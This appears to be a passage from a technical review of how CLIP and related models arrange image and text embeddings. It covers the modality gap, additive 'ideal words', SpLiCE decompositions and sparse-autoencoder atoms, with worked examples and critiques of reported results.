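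In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found that most embedding entries had nearly the same average for images and texts, but a few differed greatly, and two of these were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. The training loss gives no entry a special role, so this concentration must come from something else, such as the architecture or the optimiser. These few entries also varied widely within one modality and hardly at all in the other, a difference in spread that a constant offset would not produce.

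Schrodi and colleagues then set the entries to zero one after another, starting with the largest mean difference, and rescaled the embeddings each time. The gap gradually closed. Performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered as they deleted more entries. They illustrate this with an image at (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption at (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption at (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45):

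| Entries deleted | Cosine with own caption | Cosine with wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| First | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| First and second | 0.993 | 0.986 |

Both caption vectors have 5 as their first entry, but scaling them to length one changes that entry to 0.9996 for the right caption and 0.946 for the wrong one. This entry therefore contributes more to the right caption's score, and deleting it reverses the order of the two captions' scores.

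Deleting coordinates can also remove more than the mean difference. If the difference lay equally along two coordinates, deleting both would remove a whole plane, including the direction perpendicular to the difference. The means agree along that direction, and it may carry content.

For each of a set of object classes, Schrodi and colleagues also ranked the other classes by closeness, once using average image embeddings and once using average text embeddings. If the modalities differed only by a constant offset, the two rankings would be identical. On CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet, about half of all pairs were in the opposite order, as expected for unrelated rankings. This result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, which worked on captions far better than a random classifier did. The rankings may differ between modalities, but a result this close to chance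 needs confirmation.

### What remains when the means are equal

Levi and Gilboa, in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), studied CLIP's vectors before the model scales them to length one. Images and texts each form an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts along different axes, with its own radii and its own centre away from the origin. They think this geometry produces both the gap and the narrow cones that other researchers had observed on the unit sphere.

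Two ellipsoids with different shapes keep those shapes when they are moved to a common centre. Suppose the image embeddings extend 3 units from their centre along one axis and 1 along another, while the text embeddings extend 1 unit along the first and 3 along the second. With both centres at the origin, a vector at (3, 0) can still only be an image.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for such differences in CLIP. For each embedding, they measured the distance to its tenth-nearest image, then checked how well a threshold on this distance could separate captions from images. A score of 0.5 means the threshold could not separate them, and 1 means it always could. They compared several ways of removing modality. One method trained a sparse autoencoder with an added bias toward concepts that both modalities share, then removed its *unimodal atoms*, which activate almost only for images or almost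 only for texts.

| Change to the embeddings | Distance between means | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Accuracy of the distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtract each modality's mean | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Remove the direction of the mean difference | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Delete the entries found by Schrodi and colleagues | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Drop the unimodal atoms | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

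After subtraction of the means, the distance test still identifies the modality almost every time. The linear classifier, a logistic regression, cannot detect this difference. With equal numbers of images and texts, its loss is lowest at zero weights whenever the two means coincide, whatever the shapes of the distributions. Its accuracy of 0.50 therefore gives no information beyond the distance between the means.

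The distance test shows that a mismatch remains, but not what it consists of. Image and text embeddings could each carry information that the other lacks, or they could carry the same meanings in different directions.

### A cross-modal part and a modality-specific part

Dhimoïla and colleagues favour the explanation that each modality carries information of its own. In their model, the embedding of an input is the sum of two parts:

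$$v = \gamma + \omega$$

Here $\gamma$ is *cross-modal* information, which helps match images with texts, and $\omega$ is *modality-specific* information. The two parts lie in separate subspaces, $\Gamma$ and $\Omega$. Zhang and colleagues' model is the special case in which $\omega$ is constant within each modality.

The unimodal atoms of their sparse autoencoders include something close to this special case. A few text-only atoms fire very strongly, have an average cosine of 0.96 with one another and never fire together. Collectively, they fire for 46 percent of all inputs, which is nearly every text, since texts make up half of the data. They are slight variations on one constant offset. Many weaker unimodal atoms respond to particular inputs, such as badly cropped images or texts that list famous names. Their contributions vary with the input, so no single vector can represent them.

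Can one remove such a varying part without disturbing the rankings? Proposition 1 of Dhimoïla and colleagues says that removing modality-specific information preserves rankings if the visual and the textual information are orthogonal. To see why, write out the product of an image and a text:

$$(\gamma_I+\omega_I)\cdot(\gamma_T+\omega_T)=\gamma_I\cdot\gamma_T+\omega_I\cdot\omega_T$$

The mixed terms are missing because $\Gamma$ is orthogonal to $\Omega$. If the image-specific part is also orthogonal to the text-specific part, then $\omega_I\cdot\omega_T$ is zero and only the cross-modal product remains. Neither part has to be constant for this to hold. In the example with captions A and B, the modality parts are not orthogonal, since their product is −0.64. The ranking is unchanged only because that product is the same for both captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove this constant case separately.

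If the modality parts are neither constant nor orthogonal, removing them can change the ranking. The earlier image (0.6, 0, 0.8) shares no content with a caption D at (0, 0.96, −0.28), but D scores −0.224 and ranks above caption A, which scores −0.352. Without the third coordinate, A scores 0.288 and D scores 0, so A ranks higher. Removal reverses the order of two candidates exactly when the difference in their modality products has the opposite sign to the difference in their content products and is larger in magnitude. For A minus D, these differences are −0.416 and 0.288.

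The appendix with these proofs describes real models in two incompatible ways. According to one passage, the modality products vary so much between candidates that removing them can change rankings dramatically. According to another, visual and textual information are almost orthogonal, so rankings should stay the same. Which account is correct depends on what the models have learned, so the propositions don't settle it. Removing the unimodal atoms changed retrieval performance little in most of the models but clearly lowered it in the smaller CLIP model, so near-orthogonality may hold in only some models.

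The proposition is also limited in practice because the proofs assume that modality is removed only from the query. If a program also removes it from the candidates and then rescales them, it divides each score by a different length, as happened with caption C, and orthogonality does not prevent this.

### Why a model might keep modality-specific information

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-modal Representation Learning* that exact alignment is generally not best for later prediction tasks. Intuitively, if an image and its caption had identical embeddings, the image embedding could contain only information that can be inferred from the caption. A photograph of a finch and one of a sparrow, both captioned "a bird on a branch", would then have the same embedding, so no classifier could use their embeddings to tell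 the two birds apart.

This is an argument against making each pair coincide. It supports a modality-specific part that varies from input to input, and therefore more than one direction. It does not justify a constant offset, because a vector that is the same for every image contains no information about any particular image, and subtracting it loses no such information.

The usefulness of such information depends on the data. In *To Align or Not to Align*, Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025) varied how strongly they trained encoders to align, using synthetic and real data. The level of alignment at which each encoder performed best on its own depended on how much information the two modalities shared.

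Restrepo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method, but their evidence is weaker. They moved the image and text embeddings of trained models towards each other by a fraction of the mean difference, rescaled the vectors, and trained a linear classifier on each image and text together. Moderate shifts helped, but closing the gap completely sometimes made the results slightly worse. They attribute this to a loss of modality-specific information. However, a linear classifier can compensate for a constant shift by changing its offset, so the small losses are more likely to come from the rescaling or the classifier's training.

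### Three definitions of the modality subspace

Researchers may use "modality subspace" to refer to the direction of the difference between the image and text means, the span of all directions that separate images from texts, or the span of the unimodal atoms. These definitions can give different subspaces even in very simple cases.

The mean difference always gives one dimension, so it can miss other differences between images and captions. The example could have a fourth coordinate, with the value 0.3 for sharp photographs, −0.3 for blurred ones and 0 for all captions. If half of the photographs are blurred, this coordinate averages zero in both modalities, and the mean difference lies along the third coordinate alone. A sparse autoencoder could still learn atoms for sharpness and blur that fire only for images. The unimodal atoms would then span two dimensions.

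Whether the fourth coordinate counts as a separating direction depends on the test. Logistic regression finds no separating direction once the third coordinate is removed, but a threshold of 0.15 on the fourth coordinate classifies every caption and half of the photographs correctly, an accuracy of 75 percent.

The second definition can also give far too large a subspace. In the earlier example with three coordinates and a constant offset, images are at 0.8 and texts at −0.8 along the third coordinate, and content has length 0.6 in the other two. The direction (0.28, 0, 0.96) separates the modalities perfectly, since every image projects to at least 0.6 and every text to at most −0.6. The directions (0, 0.28, 0.96) and (0, 0, 1) also separate them perfectly. These three directions span the whole space, so no dimensions are left for content. A researcher can avoid this by finding the direction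 of the mean difference, removing it from all embeddings and then looking for another. In this example, the search stops after one direction.

The span of the unimodal atoms runs into a similar problem when the dictionary is large. Dhimoïla and colleagues used eight atoms per dimension, or 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions for the smaller CLIP model, so 512 unimodal atoms would span the entire space if they were linearly independent. The method avoids this by dropping the unimodal atoms from each weighted sum instead of removing their span. Their model, however, treats $\Gamma$ and $\Omega$ as orthogonal subspaces that together fill the space. Most of the atoms fire for both modalities, so more than 2,000 of them would have to fit into fewer than 512 dimensions and leave the remaining dimensions for modality. This is possible, but it is an assumption of the proposition.

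The choice of definition matters most for atoms such as the one for blur. This atom is active only for images, so it belongs to the modality subspace under the third definition, but it is orthogonal to the mean difference, so it lies outside the subspace under the first.

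## Can an image vector be written as a sum of word meanings?

If images and texts share directions for meaning, we should be able to build an image's embedding from word embeddings. Several groups have tested parts of this idea without a learned dictionary, first with single neurons and later with sums of vectors.

### Neurons that respond to a subject and to its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number at a time. Some respond to a particular public figure or fictional character, whether the input is a photograph, a drawing or an image of the written name. The first one they discovered responds to Spider-Man.

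*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) points out that these neurons are units inside CLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50. The name therefore reached the network as pixels, and the text encoder played no part in the response. The neurons are evidence that the image encoder learned to read and to connect a name with a face. Goh and colleagues also showed that written words in a picture can make the model misclassify it. These findings don't establish whether the typed word "Spider-Man" and a photograph of him share a direction in the joint space.

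### Composite phrases as sums of "ideal words"

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, looked for additive structure in CLIP's text embeddings. They took phrases that combine attributes, such as a colour and an object, and asked whether the embedding of each phrase is approximately a sum with one vector for each part:

$$u_{(\text{colour},\,\text{object})}\approx u_0+u_{\text{colour}}+u_{\text{object}}$$

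Here $u_0$ is the average embedding of all the phrases. The vector for "red" is the average embedding of the phrases containing "red", minus $u_0$, and the vector for "car" is calculated the same way. Trager and colleagues prove that these vectors give the additive approximation with the smallest squared error, and call them *ideal words*. An ideal word differs from the embedding of the word itself because it depends on which phrases are averaged.

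Take two colours, two objects and made-up embeddings with two entries. If "red car" is at (3, 2), "green car" at (1, 2), "red house" at (3, 0) and "green house" at (1, 0), the mean is (2, 1). The ideal word for "red" is (1, 0) and the one for "car" is (0, 1), and the sum gives exactly (3, 2) for "red car". But "green house" can also suggest a building for plants. Suppose this moves its embedding to (1, −2):

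| Phrase | Embedding | Sum of mean and ideal words |
|---|---|---|
| red car | (3, 2) | (3, 2.5) |
| green car | (1, 2) | (1, 1.5) |
| red house | (3, 0) | (3, −0.5) |
| green house | (1, −2) | (1, −1.5) |

One exceptional phrase now causes an error in all four sums. With more objects in the average, the exception would affect the ideal word for "green" less. Trager and colleagues demonstrated this with an image generator. When they computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, the sum for "green" and "house" produced green-coloured houses. They used the text encoder's output before its final projection, so the demonstration is not direct evidence about the joint space.

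Their main test was classification. MIT-States is a collection of photographs labelled with one of 115 states and one of 245 objects, which makes 28,175 possible pairs. CLIP would normally compare an image with a caption for every pair. With ideal words it needs only 360 vectors, because the dot product of an image with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Trager and colleagues compared this with full captions and with the embeddings of the separate words:

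| Class vectors | Correct pairs, MIT-States | Correct pairs, UT-Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for full pairs | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Embeddings of real words | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Ideal words gave higher accuracy than the real words on both collections, so averaging over contexts gives better vectors to add than embedding a word alone. But accuracy only indirectly measures how well the sums match the original embeddings. On MIT-States, the sums scored higher than the caption embeddings they approximate, whereas a perfect approximation would have scored the same.

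Trager and colleagues also tried a sum that mixes modalities. The task was to find pictures of one particular garment in a described scene, given five example photographs of it. They embedded a sentence such as "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracted the average embedding of photographs of shirts and added the average for the particular shirt. The score, which is 100 if the right picture always comes first, rose from 17.6 with the text alone to 37.0. This looks like evidence that a difference between images has the same meaning when added to a text. However, with $t$ for the sentence, $m$ for the two averages and $x$ for a candidate image, the dot product is

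$$(t-m_{\text{shirt}}+m_{\text{my shirt}})\cdot x=t\cdot x+(m_{\text{my shirt}}-m_{\text{shirt}})\cdot x$$

The second term compares images only with images. The method would work even if the image difference meant nothing among text embeddings.

### What additivity implies about pictures

Trager and colleagues also prove that, when the image embeddings span the whole space, text embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the attributes are independent given any image, according to the model's own probabilities. This is because CLIP's softmax exponentiates dot products, so a sum of vectors becomes a product of factors in the probability. If the caption embeddings are additive, the ratio between the probabilities of "red" and "blue" for a given image is the same whether the caption continues with "car" or "house".

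Exact additivity is a problem for a photograph of a red car beside a blue house. For any image, it makes the scores of "red car" and "blue house" add up to the same total as those of "blue car" and "red house", so the two correct captions cannot both score higher than the two wrong ones. Trager and colleagues consider weaker conditions, which require only that the ranking of one attribute's values not depend on the other attributes, but this photograph violates those too.

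Connecting each colour with its own object is called *binding*. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied it in scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each object (such as "red cube") and each concept (such as "red") by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it, with a separate average for each position in the scene. They then measured how much of the variation the sums explain, as $R^2$, for CLIP and for encoders with random weights:

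| Sum | Text, CLIP | Text, random | Images, CLIP | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes from objects | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Objects from concepts | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Scenes from concepts | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The random encoders are an important control, since even an untrained text encoder produces fairly additive embeddings, presumably because phrases that share a word are partly the same input. Training makes the embeddings more additive, most clearly for images. Position also matters a lot for images. Without separate averages for each position, concepts explain only 0.35 of the variation in CLIP's image vectors for objects.

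When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from image embeddings, a newly trained classifier's accuracy in recognising concepts fell from 94 to 5 percent, but its accuracy in recognising objects fell only from 96 to 85 percent. For text, object recognition hardly changed. What remains of the embeddings in each encoder thus includes the binding of colours to shapes, but CLIP still confuses scenes that differ only in this binding when it matches images with texts. Uselis and colleagues suggest that each encoder has its own complicated way of combining concepts into objects. To test this, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of concepts. For scenes made of new objects, accuracy in recognising the objects from the predicted image embeddings never exceeded 20 percent. All their scenes are synthetic, since no collection of real photographs contains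 every combination of concepts.

### Do image embeddings add up in the same way?

*Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) extended the decomposition from phrases to photographs of single objects. Unlike the phrase "red car", a photograph of one may also show a road or a driver, so the researchers averaged the vectors of many images for each pair of adjective and object, giving more weight to the images that CLIP matched best with the label. Some pairs, such as "blue apple", have no photographs, so the average for "blue" includes only the pairs that have them.

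They compared plain sums with sums that follow the curvature of the sphere. For the second kind, they find the centre of the embeddings on the sphere and map every embedding onto the flat plane that touches the sphere there, keeping its direction and distance from the centre. They average and add in this plane, and map the result back onto the sphere. The table gives their summary score for classification, which combines the accuracy on familiar and new pairs:

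| Class vectors | UT-Zappos | MIT-States |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for full pairs | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Text, plain sums | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Text, sums on the sphere | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Images, plain sums | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Images, sums on the sphere | 13.9 | 8.6 |

Plain sums of image vectors fail on both collections, and also with a SigLIP model. Berasi and colleagues conclude that image embeddings are not close to linearly decomposable and that methods have to take the geometry of the sphere into account. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) builds on their framework to recognise new pairs of attributes and objects.

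We doubt that curvature explains the whole difference. In the small sets that Berasi and colleagues plot, the averaged pairs lie roughly 0.3 radians from the centre, and an arc of that length is only 1.5 percent longer than its projection onto a flat plane. Vector length may also matter. Sums on the sphere always have length one, but plain sums do not, and the classifier picks the class with the highest dot product. For an image at (1, 0), a class vector of (0.7, 0) points in the right direction but scores 0.7, so the classifier would instead pick a class with vector (0.8, 0.3), which scores 0.8. If both vectors had length one, they would score 1 and 0.94. Averages of varied images are shorter than averages of similar ones, so plain sums could favour some classes because of length alone. Rescaling the plain sums to length one before classification would show how much of the failure is due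 to length.

The high score on UT-Zappos was obtained with image vectors built from labelled training photographs of the same kind, about 1,400 for each attribute, whereas the captions use no such examples. The result supports the claim that attributes and objects combine fairly regularly within image embeddings, but it does not test whether the image direction for "leather" is the same as the text direction.

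### How SpLiCE describes an image with words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) took the more direct approach of writing image embeddings as sums of word embeddings. Their method has five steps.

1. Collect a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that occur often in the captions of LAION. Near-duplicates, with a cosine above 0.9, are left out.
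2. Embed each entry with CLIP's text encoder, subtract the mean of the vocabulary and rescale the result to length one. These vectors form the dictionary $C$.
3. Embed the image, subtract the mean embedding of COCO's images and rescale. Call the result $z$.
4. Find the weights $w$, none of them negative, that minimise
$$\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$
5. To get back an ordinary CLIP embedding, add the image mean to $Cw$ and rescale.

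The first term in step 4 penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero. For example, the surfer embedding from the first section had scores of 0.48 for "surfboard", 0.864 for "sea" and 0.152 for "dog". If we treat these three concepts as word directions, the best weight for each is its score minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative, because the directions are orthogonal. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a typical value in the experiments, the weights are 0.23, 0.614 and 0. In the real dictionary the words overlap, so if "surfing" already accounts for most of what "surfboard" would contribute, "surfboard" may get a weight of zero even though there is a surfboard in the picture.

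Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because most concepts have no opposite. It is unclear, for example, what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, SpLiCE learns neither its atoms nor an encoder. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with that of a related method that learns one.

### What the method assumes

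Bhalla and colleagues list conditions under which such a description would be exact. Images and texts must contain few concepts, CLIP must encode only those concepts, the encoding must be linear, and the image and text encoders must give the same embedding for the same concepts. They do not claim that these conditions hold exactly in practice.

They tested linearity by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitting its embedding with a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. For ImageNet photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the true embedding. For COCO captions joined end to end, the cosine was 0.88. The cosine is more informative than the weights, which they take as a sign that the joint embedding is the average of its parts. Two photographs in this model have an average cosine of about 0.3, so a perfect fit between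 unit vectors would have weights of about 0.62. A weighted sum of two unrelated photographs' embeddings would reach a cosine of only about 0.37, so the parts clearly contribute, but a cosine of 0.76 leaves 42 percent of the squared length unexplained.

The mean subtraction is meant to meet the last condition. Without it, non-negative sums of word vectors would stay among the text embeddings and could not reach the images. But subtracting one mean per modality fully removes modality only if the offset between images and texts is constant, which is a poor approximation for individual pairs. It also assumes that the means contain only modality, but the image mean includes content common to most COCO photographs, which is partly subtracted from every image. The text mean comes from a list of words rather than from captions of those photographs.

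As a check, Bhalla and colleagues report that after centring, the average cosine between images and texts is zero, as it is within each modality, and they describe the modalities as aligned. Centring would produce this result even if images and texts shared no direction of meaning. Better evidence comes from an ablation, in which classification, reconstruction and the match with human captions got worse without centring.

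### A poor reconstruction that classifies well

When it uses 5 to 20 words per image, as is typical, SpLiCE reconstructs embeddings badly. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original is often no higher than with a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. Yet zero-shot classification accuracy stays close to CLIP's and is much higher than with random vectors or a dictionary learned from COCO images. On CelebA, a collection of portraits, accuracy fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for gender and from 0.91 to 0.88 for glasses.

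These results are compatible because classification requires much less of the embedding to be preserved than reconstruction does. Suppose an image's centred embedding has a cosine of 0.6 with "surfboard" and lower cosines with all other words. If the penalty leaves "surfboard" as the only word, the reconstruction (before the mean is added back) has a cosine of only 0.6 with the original and leaves out 64 percent of its squared length, but a classifier still chooses "surfboard".

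Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to non-semantic noise in CLIP's embeddings. It could also be visual content that has no short name, or the surfboard itself, if the direction for surfboards in image embeddings differs from the direction of the word "surfboard". Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The classification test also favours a dictionary of words, since the same text encoder produces both the dictionary and the class vectors. On ImageNet, where many classes are species with long names, accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary, which allowed the sparse code to include the correct class name.

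Looking at the pictures is a more independent test, and it suggests that the words can describe real content that nobody had labelled. For monarch butterflies in ImageNet, SpLiCE gave a high weight to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images showed purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" was among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and at least 70 of the class's 600 images show women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

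These decompositions can also mislead, because the method can use only the words and phrases in its vocabulary. It represents the curly-coated retriever, a breed of dog, as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This describes the dog's appearance well, but the image contains no poodle. A meaning that takes three words to express, or that has no name, can appear only as a mixture like this or as reconstruction error.

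Even an accurate mixture would not prove that CLIP itself relies on these directions. With 15,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, many different sums can come close to the same embedding, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, classification accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for glasses but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender. However, this classification used the embedding that SpLiCE rebuilt from words. Testing whether CLIP's matching depends on the "glasses" direction would require removing only that direction from the original embedding.

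## What do sparse autoencoders find in these spaces?

SpLiCE can describe an image only with directions from the text encoder. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its atoms from image and text embeddings together, so it can show whether the same atoms fire for both modalities. If the surfer photograph and the caption "a man on a surfboard" share directions for meaning, a "surfboard" atom might fire for both. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on four models and found that most atoms fire almost exclusively for one modality.

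### Four models and five ways to learn a dictionary

Three of the models, CLIP, SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, have an image encoder and a text encoder. The fourth, AIMv2, is autoregressive, meaning it learns to predict the next piece of an input from the pieces before it. This training alone does not produce a single caption vector to compare with image vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues don't explain how they obtained text embeddings from AIMv2, so its results are harder to interpret than those of the other three.

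Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five dictionary-learning methods on the 600,000 COCO embeddings from each model. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF) solves for the atoms and their weights directly, without an encoder. The other four are SAEs, which differ in how they choose the active atoms. The simplest sets negative scores to zero. JumpReLU also sets positive scores below a threshold to zero, and leaves higher scores unchanged. The other two are TopK and BatchTopK.

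With the same number of active atoms, the SAEs reached a higher $R^2$ than Semi-NMF on every model, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the rest. TopK and BatchTopK also trained more reliably and needed less tuning. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore chose BatchTopK, with 4,096 atoms and an average of five active atoms per embedding.

Some of this $R^2$ may come from modality alone. With CLIP's gap of 0.82, equal numbers of images and texts, and an average image-text cosine near zero (roughly what Papadimitriou and colleagues found), replacing every embedding with the mean of its modality would give an $R^2$ of about 0.20.

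### Which atoms come back in a second run?

Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can learn different dictionaries. If they differ a lot, the atoms may reflect the accidents of training more than the structure of the model. The numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, so one first has to decide which atom in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues pair the atoms in the way that makes their average similarity as high as possible, and call the result *stability*:

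$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{P}\;\frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{Tr}(D^\top P D')$$

Here $c$ is the number of atoms, and $P$ reorders the atoms of the second dictionary. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the dot products of the paired atoms. Suppose the first dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second contains (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Pairing them in this order gives dot products of 0.6 and 0, which average 0.3. Swapping the two atoms in the second dictionary gives 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9, so the stability is 0.9. With thousands of atoms there are too many pairings to try, but a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one.

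Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings and found an average stability of only 0.16 over all pairs of runs. They then ranked the atoms by *energy*, an atom's average weight over all embeddings, including those where its weight is zero. The 512 atoms with the most energy held about 99 percent of the total, and their stability was 0.92. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees, so the runs found nearly the same high-energy atoms.

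The two figures also imply that the other atoms hardly match at all. Pairing the 512 strong atoms with each other contributes 512/4,096 × 0.92, or 0.115, to the overall stability, so the remaining 3,584 atoms can have an average cosine of at most 0.05 with their partners. Random vectors would match at least as well, since the best pairing of that many in a thousand dimensions has an average cosine of roughly 0.1.

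### Does the dictionary depend on the mix of images and texts?

Retraining SAEs on the same embeddings cannot show whether the atoms reflect the model or the data, so Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures of image and text embeddings, from five images per text to five texts per image. More images produced more image atoms, and more texts produced more text atoms. The number of atoms for each modality therefore depends partly on the training mixture and is not a property of CLIP or SigLIP alone.

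The atoms with high energy changed much less. Papadimitriou and colleagues plotted each dictionary with UMAP, which places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions, and scaled each point by the atom's energy. In CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, the large points appeared in similar places for all seven mixtures.

This evidence is weaker than the result for repeated runs. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and the researchers compared the maps by eye, although they could have used their stability measure to get a number. All seven mixtures come from COCO, whose photographs mostly show everyday scenes. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the offset between images and texts changed noticeably between COCO and web data, so some of the strong atoms could change too.

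### What the rare atoms are good for

Atoms with high energy tended to represent common things, such as "red" or "two women". Many rare atoms were also coherent, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, so low stability doesn't mean a rare atom is meaningless.

Rare atoms are unstable because learning any particular one barely reduces the training error. With five active atoms per embedding, 600,000 embeddings produce three million activations. If all activations had similar weights, the atoms outside the top 512 would share 1 percent of them, or about eight each. Suppose a direction for yaks has a weight of 0.5 in ten embeddings. Leaving it out adds 0.25 to the squared error of each, but raises the average over the whole collection by only 0.000004. The random initialisation can then determine whether an atom learns yaks or something equally rare.

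A model may have a direction for yaks even if an SAE has no yak atom. If one run does produce a yak atom, the next run's may point in a quite different direction, and a measured angle between it and another atom may not repeat. Papadimitriou and colleagues recommend relying on the high-energy atoms and treating the others with caution. This is sensible, but it limits what we can learn about meaning from the method, since very specific subjects are most likely to have rare atoms.

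The names of atoms are approximate too. Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate an atom labelled "cat sitting" with three captions that describe an animal on a chair, but one of the animals is a dog. Their three captions for an atom labelled "wooden" all mention a wooden table. The labels "animal on a chair" and "wooden table" would fit these captions at least as well.

### The modality score

To measure how an atom divides its activity between images and texts, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute its energy separately for each modality. The *modality score* of atom $i$ is the share that comes from images:

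$$\text{score}_i=\frac{E_{\text{image}}(z_i)}{E_{\text{image}}(z_i)+E_{\text{text}}(z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the atom's weight in a sparse code, and $E$ is the average over all images or all texts. Suppose an atom fires for 4 of 100 photographs and 1 of 100 captions, each time with a weight of 0.5. Its average weight is 0.02 for images and 0.005 for texts, so its score is 0.02/0.025 = 0.8. An atom that fires only for images scores 1, and one that fires only for texts scores 0. Each average covers a single modality, so having more captions than photographs does not in itself change the score.

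The score describes how an atom is used across images and text, so an atom that fired for photographs of dogs and captions about cars could score 0.5 without having any shared meaning.

In all four models, the scores formed two peaks, at 0 and at 1, with fewer atoms near 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each atom by its energy, nearly all the energy belonged to the atoms at the two peaks, which fire for a single modality. They present these results as histograms and do not give the exact shares.

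The two histograms have different weaknesses. The first counts every atom equally, so it mostly shows the rare atoms that change from run to run. Some of these can score at an extreme by chance. An atom with no modality preference that fires only three times has a one in four chance of firing for just one modality. COCO makes this more likely because each photograph has several captions, and a rare atom may fire for more than one of them.

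Weighting by energy solves this problem but gives a lot of influence to atoms that represent the modality. Every image embedding includes the mean image vector, so an atom that represents this vector fires for every image. If it fires as strongly as an atom that fires for one image in a hundred, it has a hundred times the energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues later found such nearly constant atoms for texts. Part of the energy result may therefore be the modality gap, measured in a different way.

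A constant offset is unlikely to explain all of it, however. Suppose every embedding used one atom for its modality, with a weight of 0.8, and atoms shared by both modalities, with a total weight of 0.6. The single-modality atoms would then have 0.8/1.4, or 57 percent, of the energy. For them to have nearly all of it, most of the atoms for content must also fire for only one modality. An unweighted histogram of the 512 stable atoms would show this more directly, because it would leave out the rare atoms and count each remaining atom equally, so a few constant ones couldn't dominate.

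### One concept with two atoms?

Single-modality atoms could arise simply because images and texts contain different things. Separate image and text atoms for the same concept would be more surprising. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call this the *modality split* in *Same Concept, Different Directions*.

The modality score cannot detect such a split because it measures each atom separately. The first evidence for it comes from examples that Papadimitriou and colleagues found with their bridge score, which links image atoms to related text atoms. In CLIP, the score linked a text atom for "banana" to several image atoms, for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. Each modality thus had its own atoms for bananas, and the image atoms were more specific. The example shows that the split occurs, but not how many concepts it affects.

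### Other measurements of modality

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same modality score to CLIP embeddings of equal numbers of COCO images and captions. With standard SAEs, the scores again peak at the two extremes, and the paper reports similar results for SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The study confirms the finding but is not fully independent, since it uses the same models and photographs, and Thomas Fel is an author of both papers.

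Their comparison with a different encoder is more informative. A standard SAE computes the scores of all atoms at once. The *matching pursuit SAE* (MP-SAE) chooses the atom that best matches the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Its modality scores were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle of the range. The embeddings were the same, so the strength of the split depends on the SAE as well as on the model. The score cannot show whether the atoms in the middle have the same meaning for images and texts.

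*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, the *modality dominance score*. For each matching pair, it divides the size of a feature's value for the image by the sum of its sizes for the image and the text, then averages these fractions over all pairs. If a feature has the values 0.8 for the image and 0.2 for the text in one pair, and 0.1 for both in another, the fractions are 0.8 and 0.5, so the dominance score is 0.65. The modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues gives strong activations more influence, so it would be 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

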